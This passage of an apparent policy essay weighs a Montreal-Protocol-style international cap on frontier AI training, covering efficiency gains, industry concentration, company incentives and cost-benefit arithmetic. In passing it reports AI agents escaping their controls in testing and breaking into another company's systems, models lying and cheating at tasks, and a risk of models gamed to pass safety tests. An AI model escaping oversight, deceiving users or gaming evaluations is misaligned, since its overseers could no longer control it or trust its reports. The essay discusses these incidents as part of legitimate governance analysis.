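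On his central estimate, each doubling of all the research effort so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of two the acceleration needs. Growth in the range of tasks AI can do exceeds what the acceleration needs by a much wider margin. Efficiency was the slower of the two in 80% of his simulations, so he suggests that governments wanting a slower pace could limit efficiency gains ahead of capability. Cutting the return on efficiency research by 6% would prevent the acceleration on his central estimate, but at the top of his range the cut would have to be about 60%.

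Tadepalli calls the analysis speculative. It leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which could be a tighter limit than either of the two he considers, and AI that chooses research directions better than the best humans do. If he is roughly right, lowering the cost of running models matters a great deal for safety, and firms would want to do exactly that with the models they were allowed to keep. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on inference algorithms as well as on training, which would close off part of this substitute.

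### Why the nearest replacement brings the hazard back

The useful property of a CFC could be separated from the harmful one, because a refrigerant does not need chlorine to work. Burning coal is different, because the reaction that releases the energy also makes the carbon dioxide.

General-purpose AI is closer to coal. Customers would pay more for a model that can finish a month-long software project than for one that manages an hour's work, but the same ability would make it better at breaking into computer systems or helping to build its successor. For easy tasks such as translating a letter, a stronger model adds little, so existing models are a good substitute. Usefulness and danger are hardest to separate in research and engineering, where the benefits of further progress are supposed to be largest.

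A developer that may not use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model will try to get a better model out of 10²⁴ FLOP. Improving training efficiency is the easiest substitute for a bigger training run, and developers already work on it constantly because it saves them money. The result is a model as capable as the banned one, with the same hazard. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, their combined effect is equivalent to a fifteenfold annual increase in compute. A cap that stopped only the growth in compute would leave the threefold increase in efficiency, which is about 40% of the original growth rate on a logarithmic scale.

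The threefold figure is uncertain. The table shows what different estimates imply for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming that each rate stays constant.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed for the same result | Time until a run at the cap matches one ten times its size |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, gains that do not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | About 26 years |
| Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
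| 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 2.3 years |
| Range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2-fold to 6-fold | 3.3 to 1.3 years |
| Range given by Barnett | 3-fold to 60-fold | 2.1 years to 7 months |

Tadepalli collects the first three estimates. Several of the figures near threefold go back to a single 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Newer work has not narrowed the range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more capable models became each year at a fixed amount of training compute. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on the paper's own scale, with a median of about 0.4.

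The lowest estimate matters most for an agreement, because it suggests that a cap might slow efficiency gains too. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that most measured progress came from methods that help only when developers also use more compute. Most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 came from the move from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. On this view, gains of that kind would mostly stop if compute stopped growing.

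*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers needed to develop each of 36 innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them could have been developed under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or on a cluster of eight H100 chips. The MIRI draft would let anyone run a cluster twice that size without monitoring.

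The two findings are compatible, because researchers may use little compute to discover a method that works well only at a large scale. If so, a cap would not stop discoveries, but it would reduce their value to a developer who obeyed it. Someone who secretly broke the cap would still get their full value. The evidence for slow progress under a cap is also limited, because it comes from rerunning old designs and projecting the results to larger scales, and it covers only the first stage of training, so governments could not safely plan on the 26-year figure.

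If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as is usually estimated, a cap on compute alone would soon lose its effect. Scher and colleagues note that the size limit on unmonitored clusters would have to shrink threefold each year to give the same protection. A limit that started at 16 H100 chips would fall below a single chip within three years. MIRI's *Summary*, a short 2026 account of the draft, puts an H100 at three to ten times the power of most home computers, so the limit would reach home computers in about four years. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

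To deal with this, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a temporary halt above a compute limit, which would be lowered when broad capability tests showed a model matching earlier performance with less compute. That works while the dangerous runs still need a data centre. MIRI's researchers do not expect that to last, so they would restrict the research itself, and Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months needs some such restriction.

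The Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs prompted research that helped governments tighten the treaty. A cap on compute, by contrast, would make research on efficient training more profitable, and each success would weaken the agreement. The added incentive might be small, since developers already have strong reasons to save compute, but members would still have to police the inventions that their cap encouraged.

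### Could a limit force safety research?

The true equivalent of HFC-134a would be a system as capable as the banned ones, with good evidence that it is safe. No such system exists, but most uses of CFCs also had no cheap substitute on sale until companies expected binding limits. Supporters of a limit can reasonably hope that AI would follow the same course. Developers who could not sell a more powerful model until they had shown it to be safe would move money and their best researchers to that problem.

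The strength of that incentive would depend on the kind of agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that convincing safety research costs $3 billion and the right to sell the next model is worth $10 billion. Under a conditional treaty, a company that does the research can sell its model and gains $7 billion. Under a halt that ends for everyone at once, five companies might share the $10 billion equally. The one that paid for the research would get $2 billion and lose $1 billion overall, so it would rather let another company pay. Governments could fund the research, but that would not rely on the motive that drove DuPont.

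The conditional treaty creates the better incentive and depends more on good tests. Chemists could measure how much ozone a candidate molecule would destroy before anyone built a factory to make it, but AI safety has no comparable measure. If companies profit from passing a test that measures safety badly, some will learn to pass it without making their systems safer. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel engines, using software that recognised emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them.

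It is also less clear that the research will succeed than it was for CFCs. AI companies have research programmes but no equivalent of the CFC producers' list of candidate molecules. Some people hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment work, but Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that no company had published a detailed plan for this. They fear that early systems would be too weak to solve the problem or too unreliable for anyone to trust their answer. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they would not count on it being enough.

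MIRI's view deserves some caution, because the institute has argued for years that alignment is extremely hard. The companies' view also deserves caution, because saying that safety is out of reach would bring limits closer. CFC producers, by contrast, gained by being pessimistic about substitutes. An expert panel like Montreal's might give a more reliable answer than MIRI or the companies.

No government had put a binding limit on frontier training by late 2026, so nobody has tested the forcing argument directly. The indirect evidence is mildly discouraging. Developers already had a commercial reason to stop their models from lying to customers and cheating at tasks. According to Scher and colleagues, both faults persisted in 2025 despite the developers' best efforts, especially in the newer models that reason at length before answering. That suggests part of the problem is that developers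 don't know how to fix these faults, which a deadline alone would not change. But the same companies were also racing to make their models more capable, and a binding limit would change how they divided their effort.

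## The few producers of frontier AI and their interests

Governments would find it easier to agree on a binding limit if the companies that build frontier AI wanted one. DuPont came to support limits on CFCs when it expected to earn more under them than under any alternative it thought likely. The AI industry is also concentrated, and some layers of it are far more so than the CFC industry was. In a 2024 online discussion that Dlal started on the anniversary of the Montreal Protocol, one participant argued that, with a handful of leading developers in one country, a short pause "wouldn't actually be that hard". But it is much less clear that any of the leading AI firms would gain from a limit.

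### From lithography machines to models

Frontier models come at the end of a long supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to make processors that Nvidia, Google and other firms design. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it working. A few large cloud companies buy most of the finished chips and install them in data centres, where developers train and run their models.

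The table gives rounded estimates for 2025 and early 2026, with DuPont's position in 1985 for comparison. The last column gives the square of the leading firm's percentage share, which is that firm's contribution to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index.

| Layer | Leading firm | Approximate share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | 100% | 10,000 |
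| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
| Designing AI chips, by computing power sold | Nvidia | 60% | 3,600 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | 50–60% | 2,500–3,600 |
| Owning AI compute | Google | 25% | 625 |
| CFCs, world market, 1985 | DuPont | 27% | 729 |

In the first four layers, the leading firm's share alone puts the index well above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. Ownership of compute looks more like the CFC market. Google's share is about the same as DuPont's was, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together own more than half of all compute.

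None of the firms in the table is Chinese, but China is building its own supply. Muhammad Amir's *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, notes that within a year of the American controls on advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. TSMC had been selling chips of that generation since 2018, so the controls left China years behind but did not stop its progress.

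The number of companies that develop frontier AI is harder to state, because it depends on the threshold a rule sets. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, proposed a federal law for some AI developers. It would cover those that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Very few companies meet those conditions. The MIRI draft's cap is a tenth of that compute threshold, so it would cover more companies.

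*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate frontier AI and that others will struggle to catch up. That judgment may not last. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted news article, reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, and that Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding ability.

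### How long a lead lasts

Having few leading developers helps a treaty only if other firms cannot soon take their place. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap of between four and fourteen months.

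Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download and modify them. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models from any country lagged the frontier by about three months. That is shorter than the lag for Chinese models, probably because the estimate includes American open models, such as Meta's Llama, which were close to the frontier in earlier years.

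The trend is disputed. Alberto wrote in September 2026 that China was too far behind for the West to lose its lead by slowing down, while in November Amodei still put the gap at a year at most. Even if the lag stays the same in months, the difference in ability can grow. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 131 days, as METR estimated, a model seven months behind can manage tasks about a third as long as the leader's. If the doubling time fell to 90 days, it could manage tasks about a fifth as long.

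If a limit stopped only American companies, Chinese developers would on average reach the Americans' level seven months later, and open models of similar ability would probably follow. Among CFC producers, ICI was also only months behind DuPont in selling the main new refrigerant. But ICI had to do its own research and build its own factory, whereas an AI developer can start from a rival's published weights or train its model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei wants measures against unauthorised distillation and tighter restrictions on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

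### What a halt would cost the companies

CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue. The Claude models are Anthropic's main source of income, according to the prospectus for its November 2026 share sale, as reported in WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times the figure a year earlier. Over the first nine months it was $33.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). The third quarter therefore brought in $16.9 billion, more than the first half.

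The share price depends on that growth continuing. The sale valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, while its adjusted operating income, a measure of profit that leaves out some costs, was $1.6 billion for the half-year. At that rate, investors were paying about 470 times a year's profit.

A halt could greatly reduce the value of such a company even if it kept every customer. If investors require a yearly return of *r* and expect a profit of *D* to grow at a rate *g* forever, the company is worth *D*/(*r* − *g*). With a profit of $10 and a required return of 10%, it is worth $500 if profit grows at 8% and $100 if profit does not grow. A halt that ended the growth but left this year's profit unchanged would therefore cut its value by four fifths. Losing every CFC sale would have cost DuPont at most a few percent of its value.

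Anthropic has also committed to spending $900.9 billion on infrastructure, which is more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. The payments are due over many years, and a halt on training would not make the data centres worthless, because Anthropic could still use them to serve customers. But the company probably could not afford the payments without the growth it expects.

OpenAI is in a similar position. It told investors in October 2026 that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of the year, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Google and Meta still earn most of their money from advertising, which makes them more like DuPont in this respect. But they do not treat AI as a sideline, because they expect it to change search and advertising as well.

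Suppliers and investors share the developers' interest in growth. Anthropic's prospectus described plans to sell another $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nvidia would therefore stand to lose from a halt both as a seller of chips and as a shareholder in a company that uses them. A cap that covered only training would hurt it less, because developers could still buy chips to run their existing models.

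### The order of June 2026

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly a state can act against a single producer. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including its own employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive was the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI, according to AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026).

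Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers.

The directive also affected Anthropic's customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a business could be exporting a controlled model if its foreign employees or contractors used the model, even indirectly through the business's own software.

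The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies resume using Mythos 5 in late June, and Anthropic announced the end of the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Anthropic also said that it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, and would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Bove adds that Amodei had reportedly resisted a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and that a continuing dispute could have obstructed the share sale.

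The order worked because Anthropic does not publish its models' weights but runs the models on computers it controls and sells access to them. Amir thinks the episode shows the limits of a halt, since Anthropic could comply only by cutting off everyone, and rival systems could already do what had worried the government. The point about rivals would carry less weight against an order that covered every developer.

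The June order also required much less than a limiting agreement would. It restricted the use of two models for less than three weeks, but did not require Anthropic to stop training new ones or restrict its rivals. The order is good evidence that Washington can almost immediately stop an American company from selling a model, but we can infer little from it about whether any government could hold all developers to a limit on training for years.

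### What the companies said and did

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Their reason was that every company and country is under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma of the two-country example.

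Amodei signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, though some doubted that anyone should use it. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement, Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond, according to Gold (2026), *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

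That month OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents had escaped their controls during testing and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said he wanted to slow down because of this attack and AI's growing role in building its own successors. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and that their governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He said that pacing did not mean halting training.

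Amodei's rivals replied warmly but differed in substance. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version would do little about the danger Amodei described, because a company can still use a model it keeps to itself to help build the next one. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model.

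Some companies did slow down. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August. It stopped more of its work in September, after an agent again got past its controls, and then shelved a model it had planned to release in October. By early December it had released a newer frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *AI #197* by the blogger thezvi.

Anthropic announced on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Freedom Bunker reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest American rival is three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly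 half of it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed stricter rules than Amodei's September plan. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop its successor, and would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its own new models. Amodei still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

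Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had published an essay eight days earlier warning that people could hardly keep control of AI that improved itself without limits. He called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. In a follow-up post, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he said that Zuckerberg had called on all developers to use most of their compute to serve customers, not to speed up AI research. This would reduce the danger if companies did it, but it would also suit Meta, which trails the leaders in research and has billions of users to serve.

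### Would any company gain from a limit?

The companies might all gain if the race ended. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each sell $100 billion of AI services a year and spend $60 billion on their next models, leaving each a profit of $40 billion. If only one stops developing new models, it loses customers and its sales fall to $30 billion, while the other sells $170 billion and keeps $110 billion. If both stop, each keeps $100 billion. Neither will stop alone, but a rule that bound both would more than double their profits.

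This works only if the new models mainly move customers from one company to the other. If new models instead multiply both companies' sales by *g*, each keeps 100*g* − 60 by racing, which is less than 100 only if *g* is below 1.6. Anthropic's sales grew 14-fold in a year. Even if new models accounted for only a tenth of that increase, *g* would be 2.3, and both companies would do better by racing. They would have more interest in a halt if their market stopped expanding while training costs kept rising.

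A cap on training would also not raise prices the way limits on CFCs did. Companies could still sell as much use of their existing models as they liked, and chips freed from training would add to the supply. OpenAI has already cut prices for its cheaper models. Under a halt, several companies would be selling models that no longer improved, which would make AI more like the commodity that CFCs had become by the 1980s.

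A safer product would be the closest equivalent to DuPont's substitutes. Anthropic presents itself as the careful company, and Amodei says that rivals copy its safety practices when job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic for those practices. However, many customers complained that Fable 5's safeguards blocked too much, and Anthropic says that keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks has real drawbacks. Requiring the same of every company would remove that disadvantage, just as limits on CFCs would have created customers for more expensive refrigerants in 1981. But the safeguards did not protect Fable 5 from the June order, and no company can show that its frontier model is safe.

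A freeze could also lock in a lead. Under the MIRI draft, companies could keep models that already exceed the cap, but nobody could train a rival to them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei should not set the pace because Anthropic is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to curb China's progress through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". European producers had similar suspicions about DuPont in 1986.

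Amodei's proposal would not lock in Anthropic's lead. If the waiting period added 90 days to each generation of American models, and a Chinese rival nine months behind did not wait, the lead would disappear after three generations. That overstates the effect, because older models and human researchers could keep working during the wait. Still, the risk of losing the lead explains why he wants restrictions on chip sales to China along with the speed limit. He wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". DuPont wanted a treaty that bound its rivals ICI and Atochem for much the same reason.

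Lower compliance costs are the other possible advantage. Anthropic already admits outside evaluators and delays using its new models in research, so a law would require fewer changes from it than from rivals that do neither. Brivael Le Pogam, a critic and co-founder of the AI video company Argil, said that regulation would let developers with armies of lawyers write the rules and keep newcomers out. Compliance costs of $100 million a year would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate, but 20% for a company that had just reached Anthropic's proposed revenue threshold of $500 million.

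The charge is only partly fair, since smaller companies would be exempt and the waiting period Amodei wants is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has imposed on itself. His recent delays have probably cost the company money too. Alberto lists the view that the September essay was marketing for the share sale, but a company that wanted only publicity could have stopped at the essay. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes does not.

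Companies that wanted to slow down together would need the government's help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026), written after the September essay, gives lawyers advice on this problem, and Amodei himself says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult. A law or treaty would solve the problem, as the Montreal Protocol did when it made legal a cut in output that CFC producers could not have arranged among themselves.

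### The threat of something stricter

DuPont supported a treaty in 1986 partly because its managers thought strict American regulation was inevitable. AI companies have less reason to expect it. President Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, Voice of America reports. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want far more than the companies have proposed, and have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). While the president opposes controls, such a bill has little chance of becoming law.

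The June order is the closest parallel to the pressure that DuPont felt. A company that can lose its best product in an afternoon has a reason to prefer predictable rules. Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Such rules would make sudden orders less likely, but they would not require anyone to stop training.

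The industry can also pay to prevent anything stricter. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports regulation. Olson's reasoning suggests that opponents of regulation will raise money more easily. If a halt would cut Anthropic's value at the share sale by a tenth, or $150 billion, a $100 million campaign against the halt would pay for itself by reducing the chance of one by 0.07 percentage points. The founders, who own about 10% of the company, would themselves lose $15 billion from a halt.

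So far the AI companies have behaved roughly as DuPont did in 1986, supporting modest limits on condition that their rivals accept them too. DuPont moved to a full phase-out two years later, after the scientific news got worse, but it had replacements on the way, and the AI companies have none.

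## Would the United States and China gain on net from an AI agreement?

AI companies would mostly lose from a limit on training, but a country can gain from a limit that its companies dislike. According to the estimates available to American officials, the Montreal Protocol's benefits to the United States were about 170 times its costs, while the Kyoto Protocol's were a small fraction of its costs. The main benefit of an AI agreement would be a lower chance of a catastrophe, and nobody has an estimate of that benefit as authoritative as EPA's ozone study. We can still work out how large the benefit would have to be to exceed the costs.

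### The break-even rule

A country gains from an agreement when Δ*p* × *L* is larger than *F*. Here Δ*p* is how much the agreement lowers the probability of a catastrophe, *L* is what the country would lose in one, and *F* is the value the country gives up by not having more advanced AI.

American agencies value deaths in dollars using the "value of a statistical life", which reflects what people pay to avoid small risks. The US Coast Guard gives the example of paying $132 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If 100,000 people each paid that, they would spend $13.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the current official figure, $14.2 million.

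At that rate, the deaths of all 340 million or so Americans would be a loss of about $4,800 trillion, or roughly 160 years of national output. Lowering the probability of extinction by one in a thousand would therefore be worth $4.8 trillion to the United States, or $14,200 per person.

The value forgone depends mostly on how fast the economy would have grown with new models. Suppose the United States produces $30 trillion a year, a halt lasts ten years, and the economy grows by 2% a year during the halt.

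| Growth without the halt | Output lost over ten years | Fall in the probability of extinction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | $9 trillion | 0.2 percentage points |
| 3% a year | $19 trillion | 0.4 percentage points |
| 10% a year | $191 trillion | 4 percentage points |

These sums do not discount the future, and they assume that the economy catches up as soon as the halt ends. If it never caught up, the loss would be several times larger.

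### AI beside Montreal and Kyoto

The next table uses the middle case, a cost of $19 trillion, and presents AI in the format Sunstein used for the two treaties. It assumes that the United States would get only a tenth of the benefit if it stopped alone, because Chinese developers are about seven months behind on average and would continue. The tenth and the reductions in risk are guesses. Amounts are in trillions of dollars.

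| Fall in risk if all comply | Benefit if all comply | Net gain if all comply | Benefit if the US acts alone | Net gain if the US acts alone | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 483 | +464 | 48 | +29 | Montreal |
| 1 percentage point | 48 | +29 | 5 | −14 | Neither (a prisoner's dilemma) |
| 0.01 percentage points | 0.5 | −19 | 0.05 | −19 | Kyoto |

The cost is the same in all three rows. In the top row, the United States should stop whatever others do, and in the bottom row it should refuse a treaty even if everybody would comply. The case for the Montreal Protocol was much more robust, because the United States would have gained even if only 1% of EPA's estimated benefits had been real. In the top row, it would lose $14 trillion if only 1% of the benefits were real.

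### Disagreement about the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10%. Jones uses a baseline of 1%. President Trump has called the danger a hoax.

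None of these figures is Δ*p*, the difference an agreement would make to the risk. If the risk is 5% and an agreement would remove a fifth of it, Δ*p* is one percentage point. An agreement might remove much less if countries cheated, or if researchers used the time badly and the danger returned when the halt ended. It could also raise the risk by moving development into secret projects with weaker safeguards.

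Disagreement among experts is a poor reason to treat the benefit as zero. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that an agreement would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, as the worried researchers believe, and a 90% chance that it would do nothing. The expected cut is one point, worth $48 trillion. To reject an agreement on these numbers, the official would have to be more than 96% sure that the worried researchers are wrong.

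But the same arithmetic can justify racing. If falling behind China raised the chance of an equally bad outcome for Americans by one percentage point, for example through a lost war, that would also cost $48 trillion. Anyone who counts small chances of enormous losses has to count them on both sides, and nobody has measured either chance.

Officials may wait for the experts to agree rather than average their estimates. In the meantime they would count the benefit of a limit as close to nothing, while the growth they would give up looks certain. This probably explains much of why governments now see little benefit in an AI agreement.

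### What the illustration leaves out

The value of a statistical life applies to small risks, and a 10% risk of extinction is not small. At $14.2 million a life, it would imply that the average American would pay $1.42 million to remove a 10% risk of death, which is more than most people own. The benefits in the top row of the table are therefore more than Americans could actually pay. But for the agreement to be a net gain in that row, people need only be willing to pay its $19 trillion cost, or about $56,000 per person over ten years. Most people would probably pay that to avoid a 10% chance of dying.

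The figure also counts only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population, and nobody born later. Jones points out that it treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, while many people think the first is worse. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes without counting future generations. They think an argument based on future generations would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and that a democracy could not accept it as a guide.

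Most of the benefit disappears if the worst plausible outcome falls short of extinction. Covid-19 killed about 1.3 million people in the United States. At $14.2 million each, those deaths would be a loss of about $18 trillion, so even an agreement certain to prevent a disaster of that size would be worth slightly less than a cost of $19 trillion. The case for a halt therefore depends on a real chance of something much worse than a pandemic. The Coast Guard document cautions more generally that such estimates should not be the sole test of whether a rule is justified.

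### Jones on growth, risk and medicine

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. Jones compares a world without advanced AI, where consumption grows by 2% a year, with one where it grows by 10% a year if people survive a single, immediate risk of extinction. If *U*₀ is total welfare without AI and *U*₁ is total welfare with AI if people survive, the society should accept any risk below 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁.

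The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists express as a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When γ is 2 or more, welfare cannot rise above a fixed limit, however much people consume.

| γ | Acceptable risk for 10% growth | Acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
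| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1% or 2.6%, because people who already live well gain little from consuming more. Extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way, so a society should accept far more risk to get them.

Jones's table compares having AI with never having it, while most proposed agreements would only delay it. A delay gives up less, so a society that would accept a 4.9% risk to avoid giving up AI for good might still prefer to wait ten years if the wait lowered the risk by one percentage point. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk cannot fall any further. The post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* extends the model to include pauses. According to a correction added to it in August 2025, pauses are worthwhile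 for some values once the code is repaired.

Delay would still lead to more deaths if AI would improve medicine. Jones assumes that about 1% of people die each year, which is 3.4 million Americans. If new models would have cut deaths by 1%, each year of delay would mean 34,000 more deaths, a loss valued at about $480 billion. Over ten years the loss would be $4.8 trillion, which a 0.1 percentage point fall in extinction risk would offset. If new models would have halved the death rate immediately, ten years of delay would mean about 17 million more deaths, and the agreement would need to lower the risk by about 5 percentage points. Exempting medical AI would reduce this loss, although narrow systems could not provide everything that a general one might.

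The model also gives a possible reason for a poorer country to go faster. In a simpler version, a society runs AI that adds 10% growth a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and stops once a year of life is too valuable to keep taking the risk. With γ at 2, a country as rich as the United States stops after 4.5 years, at a total extinction risk of about 4%. By the same formula, a country with half the consumption per person stops after about 11 years, at a total risk of about 11%. China's consumption per person is lower still. But China has about four times as many people as the United States, so even if each life is valued at a fifth of the American figure, its loss from extinction would be about $4 quadrillion, close to the American loss.

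Jones's 2025 paper takes AI development as given and estimates how much to spend on making it safer. The starting case in its March 2025 draft assumes a 1% risk of extinction within ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. In the model, the best amount to spend is then 15.8% of output every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% but is zero in a third of them.

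These percentages look too high on the draft's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years comes to about 1.6 years of output, or $134,000 per person, and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values a life at $10 million, so that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. The model seems to compare the value of a life, measured in years of consumption, with ten years of spending as if they were one. With this corrected, the starting case would justify no spending at all, because spending the first year's worth of output would cost $85,000 per person and bring a benefit of $25,000.

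His simpler argument does not have this problem. Removing a 1% risk completely would be worth $100,000 per person, or 5–10% of income a year over 10 to 20 years. Whether any measure, including an AI agreement, is worth its cost depends on how much of the risk it removes.

### The size of the industry

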